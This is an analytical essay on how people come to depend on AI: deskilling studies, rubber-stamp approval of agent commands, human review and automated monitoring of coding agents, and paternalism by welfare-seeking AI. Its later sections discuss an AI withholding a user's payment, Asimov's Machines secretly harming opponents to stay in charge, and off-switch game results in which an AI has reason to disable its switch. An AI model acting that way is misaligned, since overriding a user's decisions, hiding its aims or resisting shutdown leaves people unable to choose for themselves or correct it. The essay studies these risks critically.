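The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could reach 3 by copying its answers, so more of them remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

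In the second experiment, people who worked alone practiced on 11 problems and saw the right answer after each mistake. Those who copied from the AI had much less practice, so some of the gap reflects learning they missed rather than the loss of an ability they already had. Participants were paid the same whether they tried or not, so they lost no money by skipping a fraction problem, whereas a baker who skips a tax form faces a fine. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards.

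Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism that could make the effect build up. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, five minutes of unaided work feels longer, so they ask for help sooner next time, and this shifts their expectations further. In Oberman's terms, each use of the AI would then increase the reliance that later uses build. Experiments lasting months could test this.

Studies of mental effort add less to the evidence than their publicity suggests. Nataliya Kosmyna of MIT and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. The ChatGPT users showed the least neural engagement, but people who hand over part of a task can be expected to think less about it at the time. A final session was more informative because it had people who had used ChatGPT write without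 it, but only 9 of the 18 participants made that switch, which is too few to establish a lasting effect.

Sarah Baldeo, a doctoral student at Middlesex University, had 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada use AI for ten simulated work tasks. Afterwards, 58 per cent agreed that the AI "did most of the thinking", according to Business News This Week's report on her article in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. These participants also felt less confident in their own reasoning, while those who had changed, challenged or rejected the AI's suggestions felt more confident. Baldeo measured people's confidence in their ability, not the ability itself, and people who were already confident may be more willing to challenge an AI's suggestions.

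Together, the trials give good evidence that people who get finished answers learn less from a task. The evidence that experts get worse within months is weaker. None of these studies followed people for even a year, so the baker's twenty-year decline from seven right choices in ten to six remains a guess.

### Why people stop learning

The people in the experiments had already agreed to do some learning, but a larger loss could come from people who decide that a skill is not worth learning. Suppose a course costs a student 40,000 in fees and lost wages, and would raise her pay by 6,000 a year for thirty years, or 180,000 in total. If each year brings a 10 per cent chance that machines make the skill worthless, the total she can expect to gain in pay falls to about 52,000. At 15 per cent it falls to about 34,000, which is less than the course costs. She has to decide based on what she expects,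 so she may turn the course down even if machines never learn to do the work. If many students do the same, employers will struggle to find skilled people and will have more reason to buy machines, so expecting automation could help to bring it about.

Firms have their own reasons to stop training people. Beginners usually cover part of the cost of their training by doing simple work, such as fixing small bugs or reading routine contracts. If an AI does this work more cheaply, the firm has to pay the full cost of training them, and a competitor may then hire them away. Each firm would rather recruit experienced people trained elsewhere. This can save money for years, until the experienced people retire.

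Beginners who do get a job may still not learn much. Anthropic warns that junior developers under time pressure may use AI to finish as fast as possible at the expense of their skills. Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies suggest that the temptation can be strong. In the first, about 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did.

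If machines do the work reliably, the student may do better to spend her two years on another subject or on her children. But society also benefits from having some people who could do the work if the machines failed, or who could tell whether the machines were doing it well. The student receives little of that benefit, so she has little reason to consider it when she chooses.

### Shrinking shared knowledge

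Individual learning also produces knowledge for other people. A baker who works out why her bread fails in damp weather may tell a colleague or post the answer online. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a mathematical model in which this process breaks down. In the model, people's efforts to solve their own problems also add a little to a common stock of general knowledge. AI agents give people good answers, so people make less effort, but the agents add nothing to the common stock. If people cut back their effort sharply enough, shared knowledge settles at a very low level. More accurate AI can then leave people worse off, because the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice.

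A simplified calculation shows how the decline could reinforce itself. If 5 per cent of shared knowledge goes out of date each year and people add 5 units a year, the stock settles at 100 units. If AI halves what they add, the stock settles at 50. But shared knowledge also makes it easier to investigate new problems, so with only 50 units people may investigate less and add less, which would reduce the stock further.

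*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model on several grounds. The model's result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. The strongest direct evidence for a decline is a 25 per cent fall in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. That figure is hard to interpret, because a chatbot that answers a beginner's routine question may save a volunteer from repeating an answer. The paper also argues for better ways to pool knowledge that people have checked, which would let a smaller amount of effort achieve more.

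The most important criticism of the model is that it assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, which a superintelligence could do by definition. The shared stock of knowledge might then grow faster than ever while fewer people understood it. That would avoid the collapse in the model but make people more dependent on the systems that could use the knowledge.

### "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster described the extreme case in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops". People live underground, each in a separate room, and a worldwide Machine brings them air, food, medicine, music and conversation. They can travel but see little point in it. Visitors to the surface need respirators, and when the authorities abolish these, most people don't mind because they had no wish to go. Over the years the Machine starts to break down. A strange noise creeps into the music and the food goes mouldy. People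 complain, then get used to it. Nobody understands the Machine as a whole, and the apparatus that repairs it is also out of order. When the Machine stops, the people who depend on it die.

The Machine has no hostile plan, and for generations it provides what its users ask for. Their dependence is complete by Emerson's rule, because they need the Machine to stay alive and have nothing to replace it with. The loss of the respirators is the most plausible step in the story, because people easily give up an alternative that hardly anyone uses.

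Forster's story is a weak forecast because it assumes that one Machine serves the whole world, with no working spare, and that no group has kept up the old skills. A capable friendly AI might also maintain itself better than the Machine did and warn people before it failed. But the story does show that years of good service are poor evidence about what would happen if the service ended.

### Calculators, writing and the division of labour

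People have long worried about losing skills. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful. The king may have been right about memory, since few people now learn long poems by heart, but literate societies can do far more than societies without writing. Calculators reduced the need for long division and let engineers calculate more. Through the division of labour, most city dwellers have lost the ability to grow food or make cloth and have become much richer. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* uses this record of earlier alarms as another argument against the fear of collapse.

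Losing a skill is often a good trade. In a letter responding to the colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this with the use of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

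That is a reasonable standard, but the Polish figures do not show that doctors put the effort they saved to better use. After the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before. The difference could be due to chance, and the patients were not the same, but one might have hoped for a higher figure if the saved effort had been well used. The researchers mention in their reply that automation in aviation has weakened pilots' manual flying, so the autopilot is not an example of saving effort without losing skill either.

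Calculators and writing also created less dependence than an AI adviser does. A calculator works without a subscription, its maker cannot change the terms after selling it, and a replacement costs very little. The user still has to decide what to calculate and whether the answer makes sense. Schools kept teaching arithmetic partly for this reason. Liu and colleagues argue that children who don't master fractions will struggle with algebra later. That argument is weaker if people no longer need algebra once machines do it well, but they will still need some to check the machines' work.

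The division of labour is a closer comparison, because it does create dependence. It has worked well partly because a skill that one person gives up survives in someone else. A baker who cannot repair her oven can call a repairer, who in turn depends on customers like her. But if all the repairers have come to rely on the same AI for every diagnosis, none of them will know how to mend her oven when the AI fails.

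## Delegation: how people keep the right to decide but stop deciding

The baker may stop deciding long before she loses the ability to decide. At thirty-six she still knows how to compare two loans, but her AI adviser has already compared them and is usually right, so she reads its recommendation and agrees. She could refuse, and nobody has asked her to give up that right.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over some of a company's most important decisions, but limited control over its directors. Senior executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. The person at the top could reverse a decision but rarely does, because the people below know more and want roughly similar things. Likewise, a planning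 official who signs forty AI-drafted permits a day has formal authority over all of them but real authority over very few.

### Why people check a good adviser less

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who investigates and makes recommendations. Suppose the baker is the principal, her adviser is the agent, and they are choosing a new product. Some options would lose a lot of money, so she would rather launch nothing than pick one blindly. Her best option is worth 1 to her, and she finds it with probability E, which depends on how hard she works. The adviser finds the option it prefers with probability e. That option is worth α to her on average, so α measures how well the adviser's choice serves her.

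If she finds her best option, she takes it whatever the adviser recommends. If she doesn't and the adviser has a recommendation, she does best to follow it, because α is better than nothing. Suppose her work costs her E²/2, so that each further bit of certainty costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is then

E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2

A little more effort gains her 1 − eα per unit, which is the difference between her best option and what she can expect from the adviser. It costs her E per unit. She should stop when the two are equal, at

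E = 1 − eα

The adviser's real authority is the chance that its choice goes through, (1 − E)e.

| Chance the adviser is informed (e) | How far its choice serves her (α) | Her effort (E) | Adviser's real authority | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

When alignment (α) rises from 0.5 to 0.95, she cuts her effort by almost three quarters and the adviser's real authority nearly doubles, although her formal rights stay the same. Better alignment therefore weakens her motive to check. She is better off making less effort, because keeping it at 0.55 with the better adviser would give her a payoff of 0.78 instead of 0.87.

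Having too much to oversee has a similar effect. If a principal must divide her attention among m agents, the same calculation gives an effort of (1 − eα)/m for each. The planning official, with forty drafts to check, would put an effort of only about 0.014 into each, even if α were as low as 0.5.

The baker also has more reason to approve without checking when time is short. Suppose the adviser proposes a product that will sell for twenty weeks, and each week of investigation gives her a one in ten chance of finding her best option. Ignoring interest, she should approve the proposal at once if α is above about two thirds, because she would lose more from a week's delay than she could expect to gain from investigating. If the product will sell for only five weeks, she should approve at once if α is above one third. Aghion and Tirole write that for a large enough α "the principal rubber-stamps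 without even checking".

In a human organisation, a boss who gives up some control gets more effort in return. Subordinates work harder on their proposals when they expect her to leave them alone, so Aghion and Tirole find that she benefits from having more subordinates than she can properly supervise. An AI adviser presumably needs no such encouragement, so the baker saves time by not checking its advice but doesn't get more effort from it.

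### What the model omits

The model uses the average value of a recommendation, which can hide rare disasters. Suppose the adviser's choice is perfect for the baker 999 times in 1,000, and the other time loses her 49 times what her best option is worth. The average is still 0.95, so she still puts in an effort of 0.145 and would miss most of the disasters. A loss of that size might close the shop, and no number of good recommendations would then make up for it. She may also not know that the risk exists, because there is about a 61 per cent chance that her first 500 recommendations include no disaster.

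Aghion and Tirole also treat α as fixed, but an AI adviser could get worse after an update or a change of owner. If α fell from 0.95 back to 0.5 and the baker kept checking as little as before, her payoff would drop to 0.52. She could get 0.60 by checking more, but she would first have to notice that the adviser had got worse, and checking is one of the main ways to notice that.

The difficulty of checking is also fixed in the model, but checking becomes harder if she loses skill through lack of practice. If it became twice as hard, her effort would halve again, to about 0.07.

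Finally, the agent in the model admits when it has found nothing, but a real adviser can be confidently wrong even if it means well. One can count such errors as a lower α, but the baker has to estimate how often they happen, and she has little evidence except the adviser's record.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She explained that designers automate whatever they can and leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Designers also ask people to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

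Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators write the readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm is more dependable, though someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working.

A more basic difficulty is that the plant's owner installed the controller because it makes better decisions than the operator. It considers more factors and works faster, so she cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because if human judgment was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should tell which of them to accept.

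Taking over is also hard. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring must act without that preparation, after something has already gone wrong. The first people to monitor an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors won't have. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

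Bainbridge's argument applies better to someone supervising software agents that take hundreds of actions an hour than to the baker, who can take a week over a loan contract. She says that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. One of her remedies is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. A firm that did this would work more slowly than competitors that did not.

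### Whether people notice a bad recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. People with this bias check less than they should, unlike the baker in the model, who checks exactly as much as is worth her while.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are still deciding. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too. Aghion and Tirole warn of a similar problem in firms, where counting how often a boss overrules her staff understates her authority because staff don't propose what they expect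 her to reject.

Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people consider permission requests carefully before approving them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time when the command came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of the time after fifty or more requests. An automated check that uses AI to screen each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

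The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. After fifty safe requests, they also had some reason to expect the next one to be safe, so part of the decline may be reasonable. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, since it published these results while replacing permission requests with the automated check as the default for most subscribers. Still, the testers approved commands that the researchers had chosen to be obviously dangerous, which is hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort.

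The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If people had reviewed every command after the automated check, with the same care as in the study, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Human review would have added almost no safety, although a person would still have formally approved each command.

Users are much better at reviewing Claude's work when it presents a plan for a task, and they reject 39 per cent of these plans. A plan is easier to understand than a stream of technical commands, and it gives users a chance to say what they want.

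### How routine approval has become

Early in 2025, Anthropic classified 43 per cent of Claude use as automation, in which the AI does a task directly, and 57 per cent as collaboration, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That September, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77 per cent of use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software, and about half of use by people on the chat service. The difference is partly because a business's software can call Claude without anyone typing.

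People also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that in a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users may have stopped supervising, or they may supervise differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that they interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

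The most detailed evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

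| | Before the AI push | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

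Trust in AI does not seem to be the main cause. After allowing for author, size and date, He and colleagues found that developers were as likely to review a pull request labelled as AI-written as any other. Developers also wrote about 9 per cent more comments on it and took about 20 per cent longer to approve it. They had more to review than they could manage, as in Aghion and Tirole's case of a principal with too many agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveys other research, with similarly mixed results. Many AI-written pull requests get no review, and people often steer the AI instead of checking its code independently. But when people do review AI-written code, they go through 11.8 per cent more rounds than for code written by people, according to a study of 278,790 review conversations.

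The company's code did not obviously get worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a repair than by a new feature. These coarse measures would miss a hidden security flaw or code that nobody will understand in five years. The study also covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. The results show how fast people can withdraw from review, but not whether this did harm.

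Anthropic has also published an index of AI's role in its own research, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured. The figures are self-reported, based on internal messages and documents, and the company calls the index a prototype. They also describe who does the work, which is a rough guide to who decides. A researcher who sets the question and studies the answer may keep considerable authority while Claude does everything in between.

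### Whether people can govern as ministers and directors do

A defender of delegation can reply that nobody in charge of anything large checks every decision. Ministers and company directors set goals, appoint people, look at results and examine a sample of the work. On this view, the developer who stops approving commands and starts rejecting bad plans has taken on a more senior role, in which she uses her limited attention where it makes the most difference.

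Aghion and Tirole's work supports much of this reply. In one arrangement they describe, the agent acts without asking and the principal reviews the result afterwards. Suppose the principal loses 10 by reversing a project. She leaves it alone if a better choice would gain her only 4, and steps in if it would gain her 30. They also describe bosses who build a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because such a boss knows what she is letting pass.

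However, people do not always choose what to let pass. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, warn that individuals may give up decisions to AI without realising it, and that whole societies may do so by depending on it for important functions. They base this concern on earlier writing, not measurement, but the software company's experience fits it. The officer who set the target was counting finished pull requests, which did not show that people were reviewing less. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer look at.

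Reviewing afterwards also works only if mistakes can still be fixed. A shop can withdraw a bad product, but it cannot easily get back customer records that an agent has published. Someone has to check actions like that beforehand. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

The size of the sample matters too. If one decision in a thousand has a serious fault, a random sample of fifty has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Checking fifty a week for a year raises that chance to about 93 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find recurring faults that do limited damage, but it can't be relied on to stop a single disaster.

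Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how small the human share of review can become. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors screened every action before it took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about fifty of the most serious, Mint reports. If the ranking is good, people learn far more from those fifty than they would from a random fifty. But if the automated systems overlook some kind of fault, people will never see cases of it. If people also read some randomly chosen transcripts, that would help guard against this and take little extra work.

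Ministers and directors also have sources of information that their subordinates do not control. A minister hears from journalists, courts, opposition politicians and angry citizens, and a company's shareholders can read externally audited accounts. Someone who asks one AI to evaluate another may get a less independent evaluation than she thinks, particularly if both run on the same underlying model. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. That would help if the evaluators can analyse what they find without relying on Claude.

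Whoever governs this way has to be able to recognise a bad result and act on it. A minister who receives a damning audit can dismiss an official and appoint another. The baker could hire an accountant once a year to review ten of her adviser's decisions, as long as the accountant doesn't use the same adviser and the baker is able to switch advisers.

The planning official could examine two draft permits a day properly instead of skimming forty. If one draft in fifty has a serious fault, he would find about ten faulty drafts in a working year and miss about 190. These checks would be enough for him to notice if the drafting system became much worse, so he would regain some control over the system, though very little over any particular building. He would first have to learn to tell a sound draft from a faulty one.

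## Paternalism: why an AI that aims at people's welfare may narrow their choices

At fifty, the baker decides to lend her brother 30,000 to open a bar. Her AI adviser, which makes her payments, expects him to lose the money. An instruction-following adviser would send the payment, perhaps with a warning. A user-serving one might withhold it because she would be better off without the loan, which would be paternalism. Unlike the official who signs permits without reading them, the baker has made her own decision, and the adviser would be blocking it.

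The argument that a friendly AI would tend to behave like this has four premises:

1. The system maximises people's welfare as it understands it.
2. People sometimes choose against their welfare.
3. The system can often prevent this at little cost.
4. Choice has no weight of its own in the system's aim.

If all four are true, the system will tend to remove choices that it expects people to get wrong. It does not have to want power to do this, and it makes no mistake by its own standard. It may also give people options they never had before, as the baker's adviser did, so they could have more options in total and still be unable to act on a decision the system thinks is bad.

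### Whether the premises hold

Today's AI products mostly follow instructions within rules set by their developers. A system that maximises welfare is still hypothetical, but some researchers want to move in that direction. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, a group that includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI should actively support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. The paper warns that such a system could become paternalistic if it had hidden assumptions about the good life and pushed users towards a few approved values. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motivations from their everyday interactions and acts on what it infers. It also warns of paternalism, and suggests letting users edit the proposed actions.

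People sometimes choose against their own welfare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "internalities" for the costs that people impose on their future selves, for example by smoking or failing to save. John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek gave the traditional liberal answer, that people should still choose for themselves because they know their own situation best. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that AI "choice engines" could correct people's biases and fill gaps in their information while leaving them free to choose. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of these tools is that they work. If the case for free choice is that people know their own situation best, that case fails once a machine knows it better.

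The baker's adviser can probably judge whether the bar will fail, but it is less well placed to judge whether she should risk 30,000 for a brother who would never forgive a refusal. Some apparent mistakes are disagreements about what matters, and Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, gives the variety of things people care about as a reason to insist on a high degree of free choice. This doesn't defeat the argument that such an AI may narrow her choices, because the system acts on its estimate of her welfare and could mistake a disagreement for an error.

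A nudge steers people away from bad choices without removing any option, as when an employer enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out. According to *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), nudges appeal because they might raise welfare without coercion or much expense. But people often resent being steered. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites research on reactance, a negative response to perceived threats to one's freedom, and notes that people also show it towards AI systems. Some households would even pay not to receive energy-use reports meant to save them money.

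A personal AI could avoid much of this harm. Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 are about to make a mistake that would lose each of them 100 units of welfare. A law against the choice would prevent a loss of 5,000 units, but if it annoyed everyone enough to lose them 6 units each, the town would lose 6,000. An AI that could identify those 50 people and stop only them would cause a loss of 300. One of the better practical arguments against paternalism is that laws also restrict people who would have chosen well, and this argument does not apply to a system that knows each person well. If people mind only the interference they notice, the system also has a reason to make its interference hard to notice.

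Even if choice has no value in itself, a system that aims at people's welfare has reasons to preserve some of it. People enjoy choosing, they learn from mistakes, and their choices show what they want. A sensible system would let a child risk falling off a bicycle while learning to ride. But these reasons weaken when a mistake would be very harmful or the system already has the information the person would gain from it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses driving as an example. If machines become much safer drivers than people, safety becomes a reason to ban people from driving. Such a ban would not be purely paternalistic, because driving also endangers others, but the same reasoning could apply to someone who climbs mountains alone.

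### Two stories about protective machines

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer their services for free. Their directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over most of the work and forbid anything dangerous. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains so they can live happily. The humanoids' inventor tries to stop them and fails, then returns from surgery saying he is happy. Underhill, a salesman they have put out of business, ends the story sitting with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

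The directive includes obedience, but protection takes priority whenever the two conflict. So giving choice some weight is not enough if another part of the aim can always outweigh it. The humanoids also have a crude idea of welfare, equating it with safety and contentment. A better idea of welfare would rule out the brain surgery and probably the boredom. But it might not restore risky pursuits, because a clever system could find the climber a safer hobby that she likes almost as much.

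Williamson later traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico, where his fearful mother kept him in a crib for too long. He felt overprotected by people he could not hate because he loved them. People could find a kind AI hard to oppose for a similar reason.

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes a gentler arrangement, in which four Machines each manage the economy of one region of the world in 2052. They begin to make small errors, which harm several people linked to a movement against them. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the movement is disobeying the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them. The robot expert Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, doing their opponents a little harm to stay in charge because they regard themselves as necessary for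 peace and prosperity. They keep this secret because people would be angry and resist.

People in Asimov's story keep most of their everyday choices but lose the collective choice of whether the Machines should run the economy. The Machines hide what they are doing because they think openness would make people worse off. Strictly speaking, this means they are not friendly, since a friendly AI has no hidden aims. Designers who want an honest system would have to require honesty separately, because concern for welfare does not guarantee it.

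Calvin defends the Machines by saying that humanity never controlled its own future anyway, since economic and environmental forces always dictated its choices. The comparison is weak because people can study a famine and learn how to prevent the next one, whereas the Machines treat an attempt to take back control as a problem to be solved.

### Losing options without any ban

The machines in both stories act on a view of what is good for people. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that people could lose agency even to a truthful system that tries only to do what they intend, because its recommendations can change their intentions. A system that has to satisfy people can also do so more easily if their goals become simpler and more predictable.

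They illustrate the claim with simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options. In the first simulation, one option always gives a reward of 1, another gives 4 a quarter of the time, another gives 10 a tenth of the time, and the last gives 100 one time in a hundred, so all four give the same reward on average. The person chooses at random 10,000 times while a learning program watches and estimates which option is best. Over ten runs, the program rated the option that gives 10 best 31 per cent of the time and the option that gives 100 best only 18 per cent of the time. Its ratings reflected luck, since no option was better on average.

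Mitelut and colleagues then let the value the person places on each option drift at random, and she kept choosing all four about equally often. Finally, they added an AI that recommends the option it expects her to value most and slightly raises that option's value. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of a random influence, but she came to choose a single option almost every time. Random influences mostly cancel out, whereas 10,000 small nudges in the same direction add up to 50 times the size of one random influence. An AI that used only her original values still reduced her options, though by less.

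The simulations had no human participants. Their result depends on the researchers' assumptions that recommendations change the person's values and that she does not tire of the favoured option. They also gave every option the same average reward, so she lost variety but did not end up with a worse option. The simulations show that a small, steady influence could crowd out alternatives even if the AI is honest, but not whether real AI systems have this influence or how strong it is. When the researchers limited how far the AI could change her values, she kept more of her options, a result they call trivial.

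As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems calculate a separate score for agency. Each of a person's goals has a value that reflects both how much it contributes to her wellbeing and how able she is to achieve it. The system adds up the values that the goals would have after an action, but first multiplies any value that the action would lower by a penalty factor. Suppose an action would change the values of the baker's two goals from 10 each to 16 and 6. The plain total would rise from 20 to 22. But a penalty factor of 0.5 reduces the 6 to 3, so the score is 19, down from 20, and the system has a reason to reject the action.

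The formula adds no penalty for the complete loss of a goal, which its designers wanted to prevent. If an action raises the first goal to 25 and destroys the second, the score is 25, because half of zero is zero. Penalising the amount of value lost would fix this. The designers acknowledge a larger difficulty, that calculating the effects on everyone's agency may be impossible in practice. They suggest starting with a list of basic protections, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

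### Russell's reply: an uncertain system has reason to ask

Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that an AI that aims at people's welfare gives little weight to human override unless autonomy is a constraint on that aim or part of everyone's welfare. Russell's reply to this kind of worry is that a system unsure of people's preferences has a reason to defer to them. He developed the idea mathematically with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

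In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know whether it would benefit the person it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A person who always judges correctly will allow every good action and block every bad one, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the person.

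People do not always judge correctly. Suppose the baker's adviser could move her shop to cheaper premises. The move is worth 40 to her if the lower rent matters most to her, and −60 if she would miss her old street more. The adviser thinks the move would suit her with probability p, and she judges wrongly 20 per cent of the time. The expected results are:

Act without asking: 40p − 60(1 − p) = 100p − 60

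Ask her: 0.8 × 40p − 0.2 × 60(1 − p) = 44p − 12

Drop the plan: 0

When p is 0.7, asking is worth 18.8 and acting 10, so the adviser should ask. When p is 0.95, asking is worth 29.8 and acting 35, so it should act without asking. The two options are worth the same when p is about 0.86. Below about 0.27, the adviser does best by dropping the plan without mentioning it, so she would never hear about an option she might have liked.

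| How often she judges wrongly | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 and 1 |
| 10% | 0.14 and 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.27 and 0.86 |
| 30% | 0.39 and 0.78 |
| 40% | 0.50 and 0.69 |
| 50% | No range |

The baker was wrong three times in ten at thirty-five and four times in ten at fifty-five. If the same error rates applied here, her loss of skill would nearly halve the range in which the adviser has reason to ask her. She would also get less practice, because the adviser would ask her less often. Dependence could therefore lead to paternalism even if the adviser's aim never changed.

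Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a very poor judge of its driving. They also prove that a robot completely certain of a person's preferences has reason to defer to her only if she judges perfectly. An adviser that has watched the baker for fifteen years will be surer of what she wants than when it started, so its reason to ask her will usually weaken.

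Designers could make the system less confident in its estimates of what a person wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too little confidence makes it ineffective, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They recommend that the system's uncertainty be accurate, which protects the person's choice only while the system is uncertain. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information about what she wants. They note that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself.

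Others have found weaknesses that remain even when people judge well. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may have reason to disable its switch even if the person is perfectly rational, because each may know things the other does not. The baker's adviser might have evidence that her street is about to lose most of its customers but be unable to explain it in terms she can assess. She could then refuse the move for good reasons and still be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people make errors, an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone does not ensure that it will.

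The off-switch game gives AI systems a good reason to defer to people while the systems know little about people and people can judge what the systems do. That reason is weakest for a superintelligence that knows its users well. It also makes the baker's right to decide depend on how well she chooses, so she would lose that right whenever someone else could choose better for her.

### Adding autonomy to the aim

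Designers could instead give choice a value of its own. Suppose the adviser adds a bonus to the value of asking, because deciding for herself is part of the baker's welfare. With her 20 per cent error rate and a bonus of 4, it would ask her whenever p is below about 0.93. With a bonus of 8, asking would be at least as good as acting even if the adviser were certain the move would suit her. But if the possible gain were 400 and the possible loss 600, the bonus would have to be 80 for the same effect. A fixed bonus therefore protects small choices better than large ones, and the large ones are often those people most want to make themselves. A constraint that forbids the adviser from acting without permission would protect both.

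Either approach needs some way to tell which choices are autonomous. The man's choice to borrow against his house after months of flattery was not. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) warns that apparent consent is poor evidence of autonomy. Someone acting under coercion may state her decision firmly, and someone who has gradually handed over her judgment may be satisfied. The paper recommends examining how a person reached a decision, including whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed.

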